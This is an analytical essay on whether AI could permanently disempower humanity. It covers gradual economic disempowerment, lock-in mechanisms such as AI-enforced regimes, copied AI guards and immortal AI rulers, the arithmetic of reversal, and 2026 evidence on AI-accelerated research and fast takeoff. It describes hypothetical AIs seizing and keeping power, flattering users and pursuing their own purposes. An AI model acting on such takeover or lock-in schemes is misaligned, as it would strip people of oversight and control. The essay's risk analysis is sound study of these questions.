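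People may also lose skills they would need to take the work back. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When they had to work without it again, their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 21 per cent lower. This is a decline in one skill, and doctors can practise. In the paper's mathematical model, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. But a hospital that pays for this practice may have higher costs than one that doesn't, at least until the AI fails.

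### Would people still own everything?

Davidson's main objection is that people who lose their wages can keep their property. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition among huge numbers of AI copies may push those wages down to the cost of running each copy, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. In the table above, a tax of 22.5 per cent on capital income would bring the smaller economy's revenue back to 24.

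In the discussion below Davidson's essay, Kulveit answered that property and taxation both depend on the state. Somebody has to enforce property rights, even though people in Britain or the United States tend to think of theirs as very stable. Somebody who lives entirely on investments can't fall back on wages if those investments are stolen, as a worker could. Investing also gets harder when the economy is changing quickly. Another reply pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

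These replies show how ordinary people could lose their wealth, but not how everyone could. The rich can buy shares that others can't, and they have more influence over the state that protects property. Davidson accepts that AI could concentrate economic power in a few hands, but he doubts that those few would lose control as well, unless AI was misaligned.

Kulveit argues that formal ownership and authority can stop giving their holders real control. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from medieval bodies that collected money for the king to use, but the king now has almost no say in how the revenue is spent. One reader objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this reading, the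 comparison supports a scenario in which AIs seize power in some countries and the rest surrender.

The same reader thought another part of the history supported Kulveit's argument. Most of the best writers were commoners, and they sincerely persuaded some aristocrats who read them to give up power. AIs that wrote most of what people read might likewise persuade people to give up power. But the aristocracy had few supporters as witty as Voltaire, whereas even a small share of the AIs writing in 2060 could produce excellent arguments for keeping people in charge.

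In democracies, people also keep their votes. A majority with no wages and few shares would have strong reason to vote for higher taxes on capital, and could get them as long as elections work. The gradual argument therefore holds only if voters lose the ability to choose well or governments stop obeying them. Both are possible once citizens depend on AI for information and governments no longer need citizens as workers or soldiers, but neither follows from unemployment alone.

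### Could loyal AI protect people?

Davidson also expects that, if researchers solve alignment, people will have truthful AI advisers far more capable than any human expert. These advisers would warn presidents and company directors if they were about to lose control. The countries and companies that lead in AI might have only a few dozen presidents and directors between them, so he thinks they could probably agree to stop. Everyone else could have an AI that represents their political interests.

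Kulveit thinks it matters most whom such an AI is loyal to. If it serves the American state as an institution, officials might have nothing left to do but approve its decisions, whereas one loyal to the president personally could turn the republic into a dictatorship. Davidson wonders why officials wouldn't notice that they were only approving decisions and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

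Davidson made the best case he could against his own position. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer to be flattered. People who profit from handing over control might come to believe something that justifies it, such as that AI deserves to inherit the future. An agreement among hundreds of influential people in rival countries and some 20 leading AI companies could fail even if many of them understood the danger. A person might then have to use AIs that keep more than 99 per cent of what they produce for their own purposes.

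He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, partly because competition also rewards AI that tells the truth about things people can check. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He described his notes as very rough, so the figure is little more than his opinion.

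### Is AI different from other powerful technology?

People have lived with powerful machines and large bureaucracies for a long time. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the objection that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions for them. It also objects that the worry about rapid change seems to apply to many technologies. Flint's argument is especially open to the second objection, because it applies to almost anything that makes people more powerful.

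Kulveit's argument applies only to a technology that could replace people in nearly every role, including the new roles it creates. A railway or a spreadsheet makes some workers unnecessary, but the company that owns it still needs others, and so does the government that taxes the company. Even bad governments have usually kept most of their citizens alive because they needed them. This distinction answers the objection for future AI that can do all human work, but not for AI that leaves people with important jobs.

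### Which outcomes would be existential?

An outcome can be terrible without being an existential catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization and have no realistic way to regain it. They could still be numerous and prosperous, and keep their formal authority.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? |
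|---|---|
| Mass unemployment, with working elections | No, because voters can change course |
| Blackouts, economic collapse and war, with survivors able to rebuild | No, though millions or billions might die |
| A small group holds nearly all power | Only if it lasts and destroys most of humanity's potential |
| People are rich but can never regain influence | Yes, if the future is drastically worse as a result |
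| Human extinction | Yes |

Humanity could recover from most of what Kasirzadeh describes before the final collapse, and from the early stages of Christiano's story. Concentrated power is harder to classify. Most people would have lost their influence, but some humans would still control the future, and they or their successors might share power again.

Not all loss of control would be bad. Davidson argues that well-aligned AI might govern better than people, who can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over decisions to it could be a grave mistake. Similarly, a patient who leaves decisions to a good doctor is more likely to get well. But the patient can change doctors. If people could never take decisions back from the AI, they would have no way to correct even a small error in its values.

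## Could the loss of control be permanent without superintelligence?

People have often lost control of their own societies, and they have usually regained it. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. The economist Bryan Caplan, who gave these examples on Econlib (2005), asked whether totalitarian regimes are naturally short-lived or have so far been unlucky. If they are naturally short-lived, he thought, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk. A loss of control to AI would likewise be far less serious if people could expect to reverse it.

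Human extinction is permanent by definition, although another civilization might eventually take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent.

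If people survive, the case for catastrophe has to show that they could never recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step towards disaster doesn't automatically support the next.

### How low the chance of reversal has to be

Suppose that people have the same chance *p* of overthrowing a regime every year. Then:

chance that the regime lasts *T* years = (1 − *p*)^*T*

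If *p* is 1 per cent, the regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99^100) but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years (0.99^1000).

| Chance of reversal each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
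| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A regime in the second row would seem permanent to almost everyone who lived under it. But the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a thousand years is only 0.0002 per cent of 500 million. A tyranny of that length would be horrific for forty generations but would still leave nearly all of humanity's potential intact. A loss of control would be an existential catastrophe only if something kept the yearly chance of reversal very close to zero.

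### Copies, guards and rulers who don't die

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make lock-in technically possible. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run future goes from very uncertain to having only a few likely outcomes. By this definition, a society that keeps changing within narrow limits can be locked in.

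MacAskill summarises their main argument in the Forethought essay. Suppose that one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives that AI command of a police force and an army made up of AIs and robots. It stores copies of the AI in several places. The working AIs will change as they learn, so somebody periodically reloads the original to check that their goals are still the same. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

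Exact copying matters because intact copies can be used to repair corrupted ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and that every year the majority restores any copy that differs. The system fails only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. With eleven copies, the chance of failure is less than one in a billion. Human institutions can't protect themselves this way because they can't restore an official's values from a backup.

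Regimes have also changed when their rulers died. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime's human guards can also refuse to fire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, points out that no regime can be sure its human supporters will never waver, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI supporters.

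A regime with perfect guards could still lose a war. The simplest protection is to have no rivals, but MacAskill describes two others. Countries could sign a treaty and build all their military AIs to obey it, provided they could inspect each other's AIs. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. He thinks the distances between stars might give defenders a lasting advantage, unlike the temporary one they got from castles and trenches.

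| Mechanism | What it prevents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of an AI in many places | Loss or corruption of its goals | Human-level AI |
| Checks against the original | Slow drift as the AI learns | Human-level AI and a reliable way to compare goals |
| Rulers who don't die | Struggles over succession | Human-level AI, or far better medicine for human rulers |
| Automated police and soldiers | Mutiny and revolt | Human-level AI and large numbers of robots |
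| No outside rival | Conquest, and the example of freer countries | Global dominance, enforceable treaties or a lasting advantage for defenders |
| Forecasting and control of shocks | Disasters, blunders and disruptive inventions | Technology far beyond today's, and probably superintelligence |

Human-level AI is therefore enough for the mechanisms that deal with threats from inside the regime, but not for those that deal with outside threats. The first four mechanisms also assume that somebody has solved alignment, at least well enough to give an AI a stable goal. A misaligned AI that has taken power doesn't have to solve all of this problem, since it already has its goals and can copy them. It still faces the alignment problem when building a more capable successor.

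### Caplan's thousand-year dictatorship

Concern about permanent tyranny is older than the argument about AI. Caplan thought that a totalitarian state, to last, must pass power to successors who still believe in the system. But while freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from them, which tends to demoralize those leaders, or fall behind. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solved the succession problem and any political movement towards world government.

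80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists developments that Caplan thought could make a totalitarian regime far more stable: a world with no free countries left to compare it with, better surveillance, techniques for engineering people's behaviour, and leaders who live much longer. All of these correspond closely to mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in*, which adds to Caplan's list the ability to copy an AI exactly. A stored AI can be the same after ten thousand years, while even a dictator who lived to 200 could change his mind or grow careless.

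Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. To have even odds of lasting that long, a regime would need a yearly chance of reversal of about 1 in 1,400 or lower. Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian.

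### Why a locked-in regime might still fall

Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Karnofsky's blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* is about the idea that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. He counted this idea among the weakest points of his own case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

An evolutionary psychologist makes a longer case against permanence in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*. A ruling family's values would shift over the generations, and natural selection would favour any trait that helped its subjects resist. If an AI ruler's goals never changed, it would be "static and brittle", and its subjects would eventually find a weakness, as prey do with a predator that can't adapt. If it adapted, its goals would change too, and the regime wouldn't be permanent.

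Biological evolution is probably too slow to matter here. A thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, while an AI could presumably change its methods in days. One reader of the post added that a government could use genetic engineering to make people more docile.

The dilemma for the AI is more serious, and resolving it depends on whether an AI can change its methods without changing its goals. A chess program can learn new openings and still play to win. MacAskill's regular checks against the original are meant to allow changes in methods and catch changes in goals. But Shah expected training to produce AIs whose goals can't be neatly separated from their skills. If that is true of the AIs in charge, an inspector may find that they have changed but be unable to tell whether the change affects their goals.

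Copies can also all fail at once. In the example with five copies, suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that something corrupts all of them, such as a flaw in the software that compares them. The regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is then at most 37 per cent, however many copies it keeps. The copies may not get along either. If every official were a copy of Stalin, the one in charge would have subordinates who were as ambitious and suspicious as he was and knew how he had taken power.

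If chips last five years, a regime that runs on them also has to replace them all 200 times in a millennium, which takes mines, factories and power stations. If people do any essential part of this work, they can stop doing it. Droughts, epidemics and volcanic eruptions have brought down many governments. MacAskill expects advanced technology to deal with such disasters, but AIs no cleverer than the best humans might not have that technology for a long time.

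All these objections are reasons to doubt that one regime or one set of goals would last forever, but humanity could remain powerless even if none did. One group of AI rulers after another could fall to a group with different goals, and people might be no better off after each change. Wild animals, for example, have not regained control of any land through many changes of human government. Value drift among AIs would help people only if it produced rulers who wanted to share power with them, or if rival factions needed human allies. The relevant *p* is therefore the yearly chance that humans regain influence, which could be much lower than the chance that a particular regime falls.

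The psychologist also questioned why an AI would keep an oppressed population at all. If it kept people for their labour, it would eventually find something more efficient, much as people may one day grow meat without animals. The long-run danger would then be extinction.

### Human-level AI keeps control by itself

The loss of human control could become permanent in three ways, however AIs first gained power. In the first, AIs never get much beyond human level but still keep that power.

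To stay in control, the AIs would need an industry that runs without people, guards that never defect, no surviving rival, and enough luck or skill to get through natural disasters. Given all that, a yearly chance of reversal of 1 in 1,000 doesn't seem absurd, and it would make a rule of several centuries likely. Nobody has shown how human-level AI could lower that chance to 1 in a million, which would make the loss of control effectively permanent.

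It would also be strange for AI to stay at human level for a million years. Either superintelligence would have to be impossible, or the rulers would have to prevent it. They might want to, since a successor might not share their goals, and a ban on further research would prevent upheaval from new inventions. But they would have to enforce the ban on all their own scientists forever.

### Holding on until superintelligence

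The second route requires much less of the first AIs, which only have to keep control until stronger AI makes their position secure. MacAskill calls the general idea "lock-in escape velocity". For example, a world government that is likely to stay in power for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 to prepare for the next 40, and so on.

The arithmetic shows what this requires. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first 10 years, roughly 1 per cent a year, and that the risk halves in each period, to 5 per cent over the next 20 years, 2.5 per cent over the following 40, and so on. Its chance of lasting for ever is:

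0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81 per cent

If each period instead carries the same 10 per cent risk, the government is certain to fall eventually, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million years. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, it would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. A regime that starts out no more secure than an ordinary dictatorship can therefore become practically permanent, but only if its security keeps improving.

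Human-level AI can't provide that improvement indefinitely. In MacAskill's account, the later stages rely on superintelligent planning and on technological maturity, the point at which society has discovered nearly everything it could. The second route therefore still assumes superintelligence, but at a later stage. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has no reason to accept it.

It is easier to accept that AIs become superintelligent after taking control than before, though. In the classical argument, an AI has to become superintelligent before people can stop it. Here, people have already lost the power to interfere, so it has more time. If the chance of reversal is 1 per cent a year, AIs that need 10 years to develop superintelligence have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping control until then. If they need 100 years, the chance is about 37 per cent. Slower progress still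 helps people, but the argument no longer requires progress to be fast.

The AIs in charge could face the same alignment problem that people did. They might build a superintelligence that doesn't share their goals and lose control to it. That would do little to help humanity unless the new AI happened to favour people.

MacAskill is not certain that lasting lock-in will happen, but he expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be. He attributes more than half of that reduction to factors other than extinction or AI takeover, such as which country leads when powerful AI arrives.

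### People lose the means to recover

In the third route, the loss of control lasts without anyone enforcing it, because people have forgotten how to run their society or relearning would take too much investment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take investments so large and so long that no institution would rationally choose them over AI that already does the work better. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions rely on it, and how widely the loss of skill has spread.

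Official channels for complaint might even make things worse. An agency that keeps a register of objections to its use of AI may look accountable enough to hand still more decisions to AI, a process the paper calls "legitimacy laundering".

Harmful regimes have had to depend on people, which limited how long they could last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that limit. States that live on oil revenue already show a weaker form of this effect, since they depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that variety has also protected humanity, because its many parts have tended not to fail in the same way at the same time, and that widespread reliance on similar AIs would reduce this protection.

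But a threshold based on cost is not a permanent barrier, because it holds only while AI keeps doing the work well and cheaply. If the AI broke down, people would immediately have an overwhelming reason to relearn what they had forgotten, and they would start from a better position than the first engineers, who had no textbooks. If the AI kept working, people could still decide that independence was worth the expense, unless one of the mechanisms of control described above stopped them, which leads back to the first or second route.

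A breakdown could kill billions before anyone relearned anything. Suppose the survivors had only a 10 per cent chance of rebuilding civilization in any century. After 5,000 years, the chance that they still hadn't would be 0.5 per cent (0.9^50), provided they didn't die out first. If they also had a 1 per cent chance of dying out in each century, about 9 per cent of such collapses would end in extinction. So even when recovery is very slow, survivors usually rebuild, and the permanent harm comes mostly from cases where they die out first.

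### When it becomes too late

People may lose the ability to prevent a permanent loss of control long before they lose control. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo calls that moment the point of no return and defines it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea that we should focus on when we can still act rather than on when the disaster happens.

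Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build and release their own. In the second, many weak AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing down has become politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has left people so divided that no government will take the risk seriously. Only the first example requires AI that is already superhuman, though in the other two, more capable AI would presumably have to arrive later for the loss of control to become permanent.

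A delayed response can be enough to make the loss of control permanent. Suppose a country would need ten years to train enough engineers to run its power grid without AI, but in six years the AI running the grid will be too strong for anyone to remove. Even if the country starts training engineers now, it will finish four years too late, although today the grid works perfectly and people can still legally switch the AI off.

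MacAskill likewise suggests in the Forethought essay that the point of no return could come before the technology for lasting lock-in exists. He thinks America's founders may already have shaped the far future, if the United States leads in superintelligence and AIs then enforce institutions based on the constitution. This is a weak example of a point of no return, because many things could have gone differently in the 250 years since, and an early decision can make an outcome more likely without settling it.

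Kokotajlo's point of no return is also less final than its name suggests. It depends on what people worried about AI can achieve, and they might be wrong about what others could do or what an unexpected accident might change. He acknowledges that influence may decline over several years, and that the decline may already have begun. The same reform may then become harder and less effective each year, with no single day when it becomes too late.

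## How likely is a fast takeoff?

The more likely a fast takeoff is, the less the case for catastrophic risk depends on arguments that don't assume one. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 90 per cent likely can base most of the case on the classical argument, which assumes it, but someone who thinks it is 5 per cent likely needs other arguments for nearly all of the risk.

Recent debate has mostly been about software. A chip factory takes years to build, but a better training method can run on existing chips the day somebody discovers it.

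### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Then:

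time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes 0.89 times as long (1.78 ÷ 2). If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

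The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took four months. It assumes that *r* stays constant and that software doesn't reach its limits.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 6,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
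| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 10 months |

In 2025 Forethought used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 42 per cent chance of being below 1. Estimates from past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models also fall on both sides of 1. These estimates are very uncertain, partly because nobody has a good measure of how much research went into each improvement.

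The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling takes four months, even an *r* of 3.6 doesn't produce a takeoff of days or weeks. If the first doubling takes two weeks, ten doublings take about three months with *r* at 1.2, and about two years even with *r* at 0.7. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticizes the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence, and argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth to last. Fast growth often stops, as it did for world population, which grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite by 2026.

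One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars they spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law, doubling the capacity of hardware about every two years, only by putting far more people and money into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

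The history of chips is a particular problem for Bostrom's argument. In his most explosive model, AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, and its intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months. Bostrom supported this model with a rate of improvement roughly in line with Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind that improvement had stayed about constant. Thorstad replies that the effort rose steeply, so improvement was getting harder.

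An explosion is still possible with diminishing returns, because *r* already includes them. When *r* is 1.2, research gets 78 per cent harder with each doubling, but progress still accelerates. In AI, a discovery can increase the workforce that makes the next one. Drug research slowed down because new drugs don't increase the number of chemists.

It is harder to answer Thorstad's point that evidence from one period may not apply to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in the ability to design machines lead to large differences in the machines. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person could have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Estimates of *r* have the same problem, because even if *r* is 1.2 today,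 it could fall below 1 after three more doublings.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. But that would still mean a decade of progress in a year.

The most likely bottleneck in AI research is the computing power needed for experiments. If researchers and experiments matter equally, doubling only the researchers raises research effort by 41 per cent (√2 = 1.41). With *r* at 1.2, each software doubling would then take 1.26 times as long as the last, and progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2. But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments after each software doubling, research effort doubles too, and each software doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last.

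Thorstad's last piece of evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess and Go programs. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. A chess rating rises by the same number of points each time a player's odds of beating a given opponent multiply by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad could fairly answer that nobody has said which scale measures the ability to take over the world.

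### Forecasts before the 2026 evidence

Davidson published a model of takeoff in 2023, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. It starts from the amount of computing power needed to train an AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and the amount needed for one that could do them all. Better chips, more spending and better software close the gap, and progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. After adjusting the results for things the model left out, Davidson gave even odds that the transition from 20 to 100 per cent would take less than three years, and about a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than three months. He called these figures far from robust. The transition also ends once AI can do every cognitive task, so the figures cover the approach to takeoff more than takeoff itself.

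MacAskill's best guess in 2025 was that an intelligence explosion would fit three to five years of AI progress into one, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger explosion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes three years of progress as the difference between AI before ChatGPT and GPT-5. That much progress every year would be alarming, but much slower than the overnight leap in the classical story.

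### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

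The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

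METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to keep it from other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

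The public evidence is weaker. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Automatic checking makes it easier to train models in those fields, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

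### From a doubled pace to a forecast

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from training compute as well as software, so if compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

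Cotra warns that this could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress, which fits the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes. By the same square rule, doubling the pace of software improvement again would take another fourfold increase in labour, even before the easy ideas run out.

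The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They attribute about 80 per cent of METR's extra 0.9, or 0.7, to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

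Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date comes from their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, and the latest comes from extrapolating the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. These estimates are not fully independent, because METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecast and much of the other data also comes from Anthropic.

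In one of their simpler methods, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. They estimate that the superhuman researcher would arrive in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model, even if automation doesn't speed up progress further. Better research taste eases the experimental bottleneck because an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer chips to make the same discovery.

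Paul Christiano, long the best-known gradualist, is now among the most worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November Christiano predicted AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Christiano had always expected progress to be very quick by the time AI reached human level, so he has changed his mind more about when takeoff will happen than about what it will look like.

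### Acceleration without an explosion

We would expect the pace to double at first whether *r* is 1.2 or 0.7, because in both cases progress jumps when AI takes over work that people used to do. The cases differ later, when each further doubling takes less time if *r* is 1.2 and more time if it is 0.7. Lifland and colleagues' model uses an AI-driven speed-up of a factor of 1.2 for May 2026 and 1.7 for November. That rise looks like compounding, though AI was also taking over more of the research during those months, and that source of growth ends once AI does all of it. The supply of chips wasn't fixed either, so Anthropic's experience doesn't directly test the model.

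In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson updated strongly towards AI soon doing all AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. More capable models have added more research labour than he expected, and that labour has sped up progress without running out of experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck slightly later, the kind he always found most plausible. He still considers an explosion "far from inevitable". In a revised version, he stressed that many people had missed even the moderate update because they treated the report as evidence only about dates.

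An explosion could also be too slow to count as a fast takeoff. With *r* at 1.2, the first doubling would have to take about five days for ten doublings to fit into a month. METR found two years of progress in one year, which is far slower. MacAskill's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger explosion should probably rise after the evidence of 2026. But nothing published so far makes a takeoff of days or weeks the most likely outcome, and a takeoff of about a year is much more plausible.

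A year might still be too short for people to correct their mistakes. OpenAI took months to discover some of its agents' failures in 2026. At METR's doubled pace, a four-month delay in discovering a failure covers as much progress as eight months used to. At MacAskill's pace of three to five years of progress in one year, it covers 12 to 20 months' worth, so people would be investigating a model that was long out of date.

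The acceleration so far has not itself been a disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Ten days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it was becoming harder to measure public models' abilities relevant to AI research. If that continues, developers may not recognize a fast takeoff until some time after it has begun.

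## How much does the probability of catastrophe fall without fast takeoff?

To find out how much of the risk depends on a fast takeoff, we can divide the total into the risk with one and the risk without one:

P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe given fast) + P(not fast) × P(catastrophe given not fast)

Suppose, for illustration, that a fast takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 per cent.

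With these numbers, someone certain of a fast takeoff puts the risk at 40 per cent, and should lower it to 25 per cent if they become unsure about speed. Anyone who learns that takeoff won't be fast should lower it to 10 per cent. Someone who is unsure and merely prefers an argument that doesn't depend on speed should stay at 25 per cent.

Ruling out a fast takeoff lowers the risk by an amount that depends on the probability *f* that takeoff would otherwise be fast and the factor *k* by which a fast takeoff multiplies the probability of catastrophe.

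share of the risk that remains = 1 ÷ (1 + *f*(*k* − 1))

In the example, *f* is 0.5 and *k* is 4, so 40 per cent of the risk remains. If *f* were only 0.1, 77 per cent would remain, although a fast takeoff would be just as dangerous as before.

### Estimates from individuals

Very few people have published separate figures for fast and gradual takeoff. Rohin Shah came close to doing so in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause extinction, which implies a risk of about 10 per cent. For an AI that went from below human level to 10,000 times human ability within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70 per cent, "maybe more". He trusted this figure even less than his others, because he didn't know what such a world would look like.

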